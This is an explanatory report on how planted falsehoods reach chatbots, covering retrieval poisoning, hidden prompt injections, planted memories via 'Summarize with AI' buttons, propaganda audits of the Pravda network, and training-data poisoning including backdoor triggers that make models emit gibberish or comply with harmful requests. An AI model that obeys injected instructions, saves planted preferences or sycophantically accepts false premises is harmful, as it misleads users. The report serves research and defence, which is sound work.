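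### One false result at the top of the list

Newer chatbots can run several searches and open many pages before they answer, so in principle they can check one source against another. Shah and Ozgur tested whether they do. They generated four miniature webs about invented people, companies and events, so that the models couldn't answer from memory. They asked each model 587 questions, twenty times each, and in half the runs placed one false article at the top of the first search results. The true articles were still available, the correct facts appeared in several of them, and the models could make up to 100 rounds of searches and page visits.

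The models searched little more when a false article contradicted their other sources. GPT-5 averaged 6.61 searches and page visits per question with the false article and 6.45 without it. All six models, all from OpenAI, did worse with the false article and stayed confident when wrong. People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. That human test used a small sample from one of the four webs and was meant mainly to show that the questions had findable answers.

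These results seem to clash with the finding that extra correct texts protect a system. They probably differ because Zhang, Xin and colleagues' software put several correct passages into the input automatically, whereas Shah and Ozgur's models had to choose to open correct pages, which couldn't help if the model stopped reading too soon.

The experiment made the attack easier in two ways. It gave the attacker the top place in the search results, which on the real web an attacker would have to win from established sites or buy. It also removed what the model already knew, which helps protect it from false claims on most questions about vaccines or elections. The results are therefore a better guide to breaking news and obscure subjects, where the model knows little. OpenAI has since released newer models, which may search more thoroughly.

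### Hidden instructions

A prompt injection is text that instructs the model to do something, such as recommend a product or leave out a warning, whereas a planted claim gives it false information about the world. The instruction can be in a page's code or in text the same colour as the background, so a person looking at the page may see nothing unusual.

A planted text still has to be retrieved before the chatbot can read it. Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested a version of the attack in which the attacker had full knowledge of the encoder. The attack succeeded 97% of the time on the standard collection but only 10% after they added the extra correct texts, mostly because the software no longer retrieved the planted text.

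Which method works better seems to depend on the model. Zou and colleagues found that injected instructions succeeded 62% of the time on one set of questions, while planted claims succeeded 97% of the time. In the later benchmark, which used the same questions with a newer model, the results were almost reversed, with 94% for instructions and 62% for planted claims. Filters on retrieved text have a better chance of catching instructions, because they look out of place in an encyclopedia article or a clinic handbook, while a planted claim looks like any other sentence.

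An injected instruction can also change how the chatbot handles whatever the user asks next, whereas the planted blog post can mislead only people who ask about fridges or colds. If the instruction gets the chatbot to save something to its memory, the effect can outlast the conversation.

### Planted memories

Chatbot memory works much like retrieval from a very small collection of notes saved from earlier conversations. Someone who plants a false note there doesn't have to compete with the rest of the web.

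In *Those Aren't Your Memories, They're Somebody Else's*, Atkins, Zhao and colleagues (2023) planted false claims in the memory of BlenderBot 2, an early chatbot from Facebook's parent company. The chatbot was designed to remember personal details, such as a favourite ice cream, and ignored most other statements. But when a message contained both a personal detail and a false claim, it often saved both. It stored 114 of the 150 false claims the researchers tried. When later asked about the subject, it was more than four times as likely to state the falsehood as fact if the claim was in its memory. The attacker needed only a short time with the victim's chatbot, as a visitor or colleague might have, and the victim could chat about other things for a while before the false claim came up.

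Attackers no longer need access to the victim's device. Microsoft (2026) described a practice it calls AI recommendation poisoning, which uses the "Summarize with AI" buttons now found on many websites. Clicking one opens the user's chatbot with a request already filled in. The request's visible purpose is to summarise the page, but it also includes an instruction to remember the company behind the website as a trusted source. Because the request appears to come from the user, the chatbot may save the instruction as the user's own preference.

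Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. All were real businesses trying to promote themselves, and one sold security software. Ready-made tools let a website add such a button with almost no effort, which probably explains why so many companies did it.

Microsoft counted only attempts to plant memories. It said results varied between chatbots and over time, and that some behaviour people had reported earlier in its own Copilot no longer occurred. It also sells products that detect these links, so it has some interest in making the threat sound serious. Nobody has shown how many users ended up with a planted memory, or how much the chatbots' later answers to them changed.

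If the note works, though, it can affect answers to questions the company never anticipated. A parent who once clicked a button on a supplement seller's blog might ask about fevers months later and get an answer that relies on that blog. Microsoft adds that many such sites have comment sections, so a chatbot that treats the whole site as reliable might also rely on strangers' comments. The parent can usually find and delete the note in the chatbot's settings, but would first have to suspect it was there.

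## How often do public chatbots repeat planted propaganda?

Researchers who test chatbots on state propaganda have found them repeating it in between 3% and about 70% of answers. The rates vary mostly because each team asked different questions and defined failure differently. Both differences matter in the dispute over the Pravda network, a group of Russian websites.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, which is separate from the website Pravda.ru, consists of about 150 websites that publish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), it started in April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and a French government agency traced it to a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The sites only copy material from Russian state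 media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that they publish 3.6 million articles a year.

Few people read the network's sites. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, and the network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers. The American Sunlight Project therefore suspected that the sites were meant for machines. It called the tactic LLM grooming, or publishing propaganda in bulk so that large language models (LLMs) will learn or retrieve it. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow whose invented stories the network has carried, told a conference there in January 2025 that "we can actually change worldwide AI". His boast is weak evidence that the tactic worked, though it is good evidence that somebody wanted it to.

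For its March 2025 audit, NewsGuard chose 15 of the 207 false claims it had found on the network and tested each on ten chatbots with three prompts. An innocent prompt asked neutrally about the claim. A leading prompt assumed it was true and asked for details. A malign prompt was designed to make the chatbot produce misinformation, in some cases with instructions meant to get around its guardrails. Of the 450 answers, about 34% repeated the false claim, 18% gave no real answer and 48% debunked it. When NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, six of the ten chatbots accepted that he had, though the app had never been available in Ukraine.

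NewsGuard's finding changed as it spread. NewsGuard had mainly described pages that chatbots retrieve, but Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* said the articles were in the chatbots' training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) later reported Pravda pages in a web archive that developers use for training, but that alone doesn't show that a model learned anything from them.

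The network may also not have caused all the false answers that NewsGuard counted, which made up about a third of the total. Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to one of the network's false stories, and some of those debunked the claim, so at least 95 of the roughly 151 false answers had no such link. Two of the ten chatbots never show their sources, so some of these answers may have drawn on the network without citing it. Others may have come from the state media that the network copies, or from a chatbot accepting the premise of a loaded question.

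### A third or a twentieth

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure. On 22 April 2025, almost seven weeks after NewsGuard's report, they asked four chatbots 13 questions. They asked each chatbot every question eight times, four from Manchester and four from Bern, because answers can vary by chance and by location. Only 21 of the 416 answers supported the false claim.

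| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 15 false claims that the network had spread | 5 questions from NewsGuard's audit, 3 on widely debunked claims, 5 on details from Pravda stories |
| Wording | Neutral, leading and malign, a third each | Neutral, asking for a yes or no |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Grok) |
| Counted as false | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat urging caution | Confirming the claim |
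| False answers | About 151 of 450 (34%) | 21 of 416 (5%) |
| Answers linking to the network | 56 of 450 (12%) | 34 of 416 (8%) |

Both audits found that chatbots sometimes link to the network's pages. They differ much more on how often chatbots repeat its false claims, which NewsGuard found to be far more common. The wording of the questions probably explains a lot of this difference. A chatbot can simply answer no to "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", but to correct "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" it has to contradict the user, which sycophancy makes less likely. NewsGuard's headline figure combines both kinds of question with malign prompts, which test whether a chatbot will help a propagandist.

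Loaded wording can't be the whole explanation, though. NewsGuard also asked a neutral question about whether fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump. Four of the ten chatbots said yes, based on a video that a Russian influence operation had staged.

Alyukov and colleagues also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, and for grouping answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The second criticism seems too strong, because NewsGuard's rules counted an answer as a debunk if it classified the claim as misinformation. But NewsGuard counted an answer as false if it repeated the claim and told the user to be careful, and people could reasonably disagree with that choice.

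The lower figure also has problems. Asking a chatbot the same question eight times shows how consistent it is, but adds little information about how it handles other questions. The appendices to the study by Alyukov and colleagues show that all 34 Pravda links came from two chatbots answering five questions. Copilot produced 28 of them, and on three of the questions it linked to the network all eight times. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers. A different choice of four chatbots could easily have halved or doubled the false-claim rate. The researchers call the study preliminary.

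Alyukov and colleagues also ran their test after NewsGuard had embarrassed the companies, so they might have missed answers that had already been fixed. The Decoder reports that Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly in March 2025 and cited the network's posts on the Russian social platform VK instead. But the researchers still found Copilot linking to the sites in late April, so any fix was incomplete.

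NewsGuard's figure of one third therefore fairly describes how ten chatbots did when someone pressed them hard on claims known to be circulating. The 5% figure describes how four popular chatbots answered plain questions, most of them on obscure subjects. Neither figure measures how often ordinary users receive false answers, because most people never ask about Azov fighters or Zelensky's social media policy. Only the companies know how often people ask such questions, and Alyukov and colleagues want them to publish aggregated data on how people use chatbots.

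A later and larger study supports the lower figure. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, describe an audit published that December in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. They found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested, even when asked about stories the Kremlin is pushing. The chatbots did so even less when asked general questions about Ukraine. When they gave the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

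Greene and Shapiro think earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they were too small. Size can't be the only reason, because a small sample makes a rate imprecise but is as likely to make it too low as too high. The audit by Alyukov and colleagues was also no bigger than NewsGuard's. The choice and wording of the questions seem a likelier cause.

### Grooming or data voids

Alyukov and colleagues argued that the false answers they found came from data voids, not grooming. If grooming had worked, they reasoned, chatbots would cite the network on all sorts of subjects. But no chatbot linked to it in reply to the three general questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. The links appeared only in answers to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 laboratories developing biological weapons in Armenia. Reputable newspapers hadn't written about that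 story, so a chatbot that searched for it found the network's version and little else. Germain's hot dog ranking got into chatbots' answers for the same reason.

The researchers could not rule out that the chatbots had made things up. They thought this unlikely because several chatbots gave the same false answer to the same question and none of the links was invented.

The two explanations are less opposed than the paper's title implies. A data void can lead a chatbot to repeat a planted falsehood only if someone has published it. Had nobody written about 13 laboratories in Armenia, a chatbot searching for them would have found nothing. So a network that publishes millions of articles may fill many voids, whether or not it targets them. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that it does, since its sites copy pro-Kremlin stories regardless of whether the Western press has covered the subject. That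 is a good argument about the network's intentions, but the chatbot gives the same answer either way. Their results do count against a bigger fear, that sheer volume has tilted chatbots' answers on widely covered subjects.

Someone can also fill a data void on purpose. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) set up 56 data voids, published one page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The planted page turned up in 31% of all answers, and in 42.3% when it was on one of the more visible sites. The chatbots attached a warning to only 26.8% of the answers that used or cited it. Asking in a sceptical tone made little difference. The 31% and 42.3% figures are a generous measure of success, because they include answers that gave the page's content without endorsing it. The experiment also starts with a user who already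 has a reason to ask, such as seeing an unfamiliar supplement recommended on a parents' forum.

The highest failure rates come from tests confined to such subjects. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index, reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large, a French model, in 71%. The researchers chose subjects on which they had already shown that a void existed. The result is compatible with Greene and Shapiro's low rates, since most questions about Ukraine do not involve a void. Both percentages include contested claims as well as false ones, so they don't measure false claims alone.

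Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. NPR, the American public radio network, describes the paper in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). It adds that Wack and other researchers found that fact-checks may greatly improve a model's answers once they are in its training data.

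*Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* measures the effect of fact-checks on four models' answers about 63 fabrications from eight influence operations. Across 2,268 answers, the models rejected the fabrication 81% of the time and repeated it 3% of the time. The other 16% of answers would have left a reader unable to tell whether the fabrication was true. The models rejected 93% of the fabrications that a certified fact-checking organisation had debunked, compared with 76% of the rest. Fact-checks may not explain all of that 17-point gap, because fact-checkers tend to pick claims that are already spreading widely, and newspapers may well have corrected those too.

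Publishing a correction doesn't always stop chatbots from repeating a false claim. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked several chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online. The chatbots gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact had written about the subject.

### What counts as a failure

NewsGuard also regularly audits chatbots for false claims in the news. In the June 2025 audit, *AI False Claims Monitor*, Talbot and Olson (2025) put ten false claims to 11 chatbots in the usual three ways. Of the 330 answers, 94 contained the false claim, 38 were non-responses and 198 were debunks. These counts can produce at least three different headline percentages, depending on the definition used.

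| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False answers as a share of all answers | 94 ÷ 330 | 28% |
| False answers and non-responses as a share of all answers | (94 + 38) ÷ 330 | 40% |
| False answers as a share of those that took a position | 94 ÷ (94 + 198) | 32% |

NewsGuard published the first two figures and called the second the "fail rate". The name is reasonable, since a chatbot that can't say whether a rumour is true has failed to help. But "40% failed" doesn't mean "40% spread falsehoods", because 38 of the failed answers spread none.

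Counting non-responses as failures can reverse a trend. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that leading chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same period, non-responses fell from 31% to zero, as chatbots gained web search and stopped declining to answer. The remaining responses were debunks, which must have risen from 51% to 65%. So the false-claim rate nearly doubled, while the fail rate, which also counts non-responses, fell from 49% to 35%. Whether users were better off depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer, and it could be much worse for someone deciding whether to evacuate a town.

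In January 2026 the rate was a little over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), which again tested 11 chatbots on ten claims. NewsGuard repeated the test in May with the same numbers of chatbots and claims. Readers have to fill in a form to get the full reports. The drop from 35% may not be progress, because NewsGuard draws its claims from current news, and with only ten at a time, one unusually convincing rumour can shift the result by several points.

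Not all of these rumours are planted. The claim that chatbots repeated most in June 2025 was that flight-tracking data showed a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown into Iran during its war with Israel. Six of the 11 chatbots confirmed it. The Telegraph, a British newspaper, and the Australian site News.com.au had also promoted the story, so a chatbot that relied on established news outlets could still have got it wrong.

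A test by the British think tank Demos is similarly ambiguous. It used 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by the late head of Russia's Wagner mercenaries and sanctioned by the EU. One claim was that Ukraine puts the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products. Nilsson-Julien reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 16.6% of answers endorsed the group's material or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected the claims. The failure rate is therefore about 17%, or about 48% if leaving out the sanctions counts as a failure. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model that was available only to developers, and Mistral objected that a raw model differs from its finished assistant.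 Both objections are fair if the test is meant to show what the public sees.

NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in finding high failure rates, because it sells reliability data to AI companies. NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian Infection* describes an experiment, presented by the company's chief operating officer, that used NewsGuard's data as guardrails for commercial models. This interest doesn't make the counts wrong, and NewsGuard publishes its scoring rules. But it takes the claims from its own proprietary database and grades the answers itself, so outsiders can't easily check whether it chose unusually difficult claims.

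### Chatbots compared with search engines

NPR and NewsGuard ran a test together in July 2026, and NPR graded the answers. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The two organisations wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each narrative, but no malign prompts. NewsGuard's staff put the 30 questions to the six most widely used chatbots in the United States, all with access to the web. NPR also ran the questions through search engines, a step missing from the audits described so far.

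NPR checked whether each answer began by correcting the falsehood, examined the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. It rated answers that did all three as debunks, those that did none as complete failures, and the rest as muddled. On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. In one case, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June. When asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all the chatbots tested pointed out that the question's premise was false.

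Some of the muddled answers would have misled a hurried reader. Meta AI said that the French magazine Le Point had reported on thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally. Le Point had published no such report, and the story came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI warned that it couldn't find official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

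For the comparison with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures. A search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Even by this lenient standard, the search engines failed more often than the chatbots. One of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have raised the group's failure rate.

The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots and failed outright more often than the ordinary links. Google's summaries debunked the narratives most of the time, Microsoft Bing's failed to do so most of the time, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. This comparison is rough, because Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions and Bing for fewer than half. The summaries' poor performance is the most worrying result in the test, because far more Americans see search summaries than get news from chatbots.

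Google disagreed with the method. Its spokesperson said that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that such questions are rare and don't represent normal use. The point about context is a partial defense of muddled answers, but it hardly applies to complete failures. The point about rarity is true of every audit of this kind. NPR's test shows what happens when somebody asks about a planted story, but it doesn't measure how many people ask. Even a rare question can matter if a campaign has just given thousands of people a reason to ask it.

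Google also said it had updated some of the answers, and Bing stopped showing summaries for the failed questions that NPR had sent to Microsoft. These fixes help people who ask those exact questions, but an audit that reuses the questions next year will partly measure the fixes.

NPR found that about a quarter of the answers fell short in some way, which is close to NewsGuard's own result. This offers some reassurance about NewsGuard's grading, but less about the choice of claims, because NewsGuard chose them in both cases.

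### The language of the question

All of NPR's questions were in English. In July 2026, Lin and Blachez found that chatbots repeated pro-China claims in 24% of answers in English and 33% in Mandarin, based on 220 answers in each language and excluding the malign prompts. When asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, Mistral's chatbot said it had found no credible evidence of one. When asked in Mandarin, it said yes and cited Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency.

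| Share of answers repeating the claim | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Five claims about Taiwan | 33% | 38% |
| Five claims about the West | 15% | 25% |

The subject made more difference than the language. Even in English, chatbots repeated the claims about Taiwan more than twice as often as those about the West. Lin and Blachez of NewsGuard also suggest a data void as the cause, because the international press covers little local news from Taiwan and Chinese state media therefore dominate the search results. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi didn't fit the overall pattern, as they did worse in English than in Mandarin.

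There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. With equal numbers of claims in each group, the two Mandarin rates should average to the overall rate of 33%, but they average 31.5%. The list of chatbots is also odd, because it includes the recent ChatGPT-5.5 alongside Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, although Alyukov and colleagues had tested the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash 15 months earlier. Either the list was out of date or the audit tested old models. If it tested old models and newer versions do better, it would overstate the problem.

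A study of Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election found a larger gap between languages, though it counted sources rather than falsehoods. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), produced for a NATO research centre in Riga, covers 18,263 answers from four AI assistants. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of their Russian answers, 9.8% of their English answers and 4.0% of their Latvian answers.

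Latvian has far fewer speakers than Russian or English, so a small language doesn't always make a chatbot vulnerable to propaganda. The risk may depend on who publishes in that language. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes a worse situation in Icelandic, where trustworthy material on many questions about a contested referendum was scarce or absent. A propagandist could fill that gap quite cheaply.

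Counting how often chatbots cite propaganda can overstate how often they repeat it, because a chatbot can cite a source in order to reject it. Siskind (2026), in *AI-Amplified Narratives*, reports that major AI platforms, when asked about international conflicts, cite propaganda that suits America's adversaries most of the time. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, 34 answers linked to the Pravda network, but only four used the link to support a false claim. Another ten described the matter as one of "conflicting reports", which does little to correct a false claim, and only one warned that the site was known for disinformation.

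In Latvia the share of answers citing hostile-state sources did not rise before the vote. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues take this as a sign that the differences came mainly from how the assistants retrieve their sources.

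## Can false material in training data change what a model asserts?

Researchers have repeatedly changed what models assert by adding false text to their training data, sometimes in tiny amounts. It is much harder to tell whether this has happened to public chatbots, because their developers rarely disclose what they train on.

### How repetition makes a claim more probable

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training software calculates a penalty called the loss. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. The software then adjusts the model's numbers slightly to lower the loss.

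Suppose many passages in the training text discuss whether a child with a cold can have the measles vaccine. A share f of them say "can" and the rest say "cannot". If the model gives "can" a probability of p, and "cannot" the remaining 1 − p, its average loss is

L(p) = −f log p − (1 − f) log(1 − p)

The loss curve is flat where f/p = (1 − f)/(1 − p), so the loss is lowest at p = f. Training therefore pushes the model's probability towards the share of passages that make the claim, whether or not the claim is true. If 98 passages say "can" and 2 say "cannot", the model's probability for "can" should settle near 98%. An attacker who added 100 false passages would bring that down to 49%. On a subject with only two passages, both correct, the same 100 would cut the probability of the right answer to about 2%, so data voids are a weakness in training as well as in retrieval.

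Counting passages in the training data gives only a rough idea of what a model will say, because models apply what they learn from one wording to others, developers delete duplicate pages, and later training on sample answers further changes how likely each answer is.

Planting a claim this way is slower than getting a chatbot to retrieve it, but the claim is harder to remove.

| | Page that a chatbot retrieves | Text in training data |
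|---|---|---|
| Time to take effect | Less than a day in Germain's hot dog test | Usually months, until the developer releases a model trained on newer text |
| How long it lasts | As long as the page keeps appearing in searches | As long as the model is in use, and perhaps in later models trained on the same text |
| How to remove it | Block the page or website | Filter the text and train again, or train further on corrections |

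According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, medical tools that search documents often face a more pressing risk from instructions hidden in those documents than from data poisoning.

### One token in 100,000

The best-known experiment on poisoning a model with false claims is *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, which Alber, Yang and colleagues published in Nature Medicine in 2025. They trained models on altered copies of The Pile, a public collection of training text. TechSpot reports that they chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, which came up in about 4.5% of The Pile's documents. They replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on one of the three fields with convincing false articles written by GPT-3.5. The resulting models gave more misinformation on the targeted topics and more harmful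 answers on other medical subjects.

The researchers then replaced less of the training data to find the smallest amount that would have an effect. Harmful answers still rose by 4.8% when 0.001% of the data was replaced, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that 2,000 articles replaced one million of 100 billion tokens. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers were wrong at this level, but that is a share of all answers rather than an increase. The 4.8% rise is modest, and it came from prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, so it doesn't measure how often a patient with an ordinary question would get one.

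The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on all five medical benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), so a hospital that chose a model by its scores would have had no warning. The scores may have held up because the questions cover all of medicine and the false claims affect only a small part of it. TechSpot reports that neither rewording the prompts nor further training on instructions fixed the models, although the researchers built a filter that checks answers against a medical database.

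NYU Langone, the hospital system behind the study, says the team put misinformation into GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. This seems to be a mistake, since outsiders can't edit OpenAI's training data and other accounts describe models trained on altered copies of The Pile. The researchers did estimate that poisoning the largest LLaMA 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles costing less than $100 in total to generate. The estimate uses 20 times as many articles for 20 times as much text, so it assumes that an attacker always needs the same share of the training data.

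### Why 250 documents could plant a trigger

A larger experiment later that year suggests that this assumption can be wrong. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

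With 250 poisoned documents in the training data, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, it worked about as well on the largest models as on the smallest, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text and the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of their tokens.

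The models had learned to respond to a code phrase with nonsense, but the experiment did not test whether 250 documents could make them assert anything false. DFRLab nevertheless cites the study as evidence that 250 documents can "compromise the answers" of very large and highly capable models.

By the formula above, a false claim should be harder to plant than a trigger. No clean page contains the trigger, so the attacker wrote every passage in which it appears, and f stays at 100% however much clean text the developer adds. But a larger training set will contain more correct pages about vaccines and colds, so an attacker would need more false pages to keep f as high. A claim about an obscure clinic might behave more like the trigger, because few correct pages would compete with it. This argument relies on a simplified model of training and would need to be tested.

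Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and with one planted during the later training on sample answers. In the second case, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the number of clean ones, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. One dishonest contractor hired to write sample answers might therefore supply enough poisoned ones. However, the attack made the model comply with harmful requests, and it again worked only when the trigger was present.

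Further training on clean text gradually weakened the switch to German. The researchers did not test whether the triggers planted at the start would survive the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. It also says an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the training set.

### Planted claims about capitals and bushfires

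Other researchers have planted false claims with no trigger. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) trained existing models further on plausible falsehoods. At poisoning ratios of 50% to 100%, more than 55% of answers flipped from correct to false, while the models' overall performance held up. These ratios, which the paper describes as moderate, are far higher than the 0.001% in the medical experiment.

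A planted claim can affect a model's direct answers much more than decisions that depend on them. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on 1,000 false statements per country about its capital, such as that the capital of France is Berlin. In comparisons between the true and false capitals, the models preferred the false one at least 95% of the time. The researchers then used the models in a guessing game, in which a fixed rule picked one of eight city cards based on a model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions. The rule picked the false capital in only 3% to 21% of games, 2 to 14 percentage points more often than with models trained on true statements.

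Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had actually taken legal action against 183 people but charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu tested the models with twelve prompts about the fires, ten of which did not mention arson. After training on 100 passages containing the false claim, the models asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

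Only seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183, so a fact-checker who searched for it would have missed more than half of them. Most of the effect came from the wording. When the passages gave the correct number, 24, but called the charges arrests for arson, 58% of answers still contained the false claim. The passages made up 1.76% of the text in this extra round of training, again a far larger share than in the medical experiment.

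Tian and Rizoiu's results suggest that further training can partly undo the effects of poisoned training data, although DFRLab calls a full retrain the only fix. More training on text that left out the false statements did not remove them. Training on the true statements did, and the models went back to preferring the right capital in at least 96% of comparisons. But the guessing game then found the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance, compared with 88.4% for models that had received the same corrections but never the false statements.

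That result comes from a single model trained three times, and it applies to training in which false statements replaced the true ones. When the researchers put false statements beside the true ones, which is closer to what happens on the web, the game still succeeded 82.7% of the time after correction.

### From a web page to a training set

These researchers placed text directly in a training set, which an attacker on the open web can't do. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive that adds roughly 2 billion pages in each monthly release. They strip out menus and code, and discard pages that look like spam or fail other quality tests.

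Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much planted text would survive this process if an attacker posted it in comment sections. They inserted comments into archived copies of pages, so no live website was affected, and multiplied three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

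P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About one attempt in 750 would therefore succeed, so an attacker who wanted 250 planted pages in the training set would need roughly 190,000 attempts, which automated software could make. The real success rate is probably lower, because the estimate counts every page with comments as open to new ones and does not account for moderators who delete spam. Online advertisements failed completely because the crawler does not save their text.

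Graf and colleagues also trained small models on planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The models' preferences shifted as intended, but later training on sample answers removed much of the effect. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, and one about ten times larger kept less than 15%. This seems to conflict with the medical experiment, in which such training didn't help, but the two experiments covered different topics and used different procedures for the later training. Neither shows what would happen to a commercial model, which goes through far more of this training.

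DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, counted 37 English-language articles from the Pravda network in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. If all 40,000 had been in a single monthly release, they would have made up 0.002% of it. That is twice the smallest share in the medical experiment, so the small amount alone doesn't make the articles harmless. But the medical misinformation went straight into the training set, whereas Pravda's pages would first have to pass each developer's filters.

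DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned from the network because the model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, has training data that ends in December 2023, before most of the network's articles existed. DFRLab instead gave the model the opening sentence of older propaganda articles and checked whether the model produced the rest.

- The model reproduced almost word for word an article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times.
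- It reproduced nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.
- It reproduced no articles from Glassbridge, a pro-China network. Many of Glassbridge's pages load their text only when a browser runs the page's code, which the crawler doesn't do, so the archive had saved empty shells.

The Doppelgänger result shows why a page's presence in a crawl doesn't prove that it influenced a model. Meta may have filtered out the pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them. Testing for memorised text can also mislead. A model that can recite RT's article might still say the claim is false when a user asks about the laboratories. The bushfire experiment showed that a model can also learn a story without memorising its wording. DFRLab's prediction that Pravda's articles will "almost certainly"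 skew future answers goes beyond this evidence.

### State media in the training data

Ordinary state-controlled media reach training data on a much larger scale than the Pravda network does. Waight, Yang and colleagues investigated the effect in six linked studies in *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026). Five are about China and use what the researchers call state-coordinated media, which consists of about 530,000 newspaper articles that follow government scripts and about 200,000 from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

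| Study | What the researchers did | Main result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compared the state articles with 189 million Chinese-language pages in CulturaX, a public training set | 1.64% of the pages shared long stretches of text with them | Shows presence in public training data |
| 2 | Gave commercial models the first half of 20-word phrases typical of the state articles | The models completed 3% to almost 10% of them | Suggests presence in commercial training data |
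| 3 | Trained a Llama 2 model further on scripted news | After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government almost 80% of the time | Causal, for this model |
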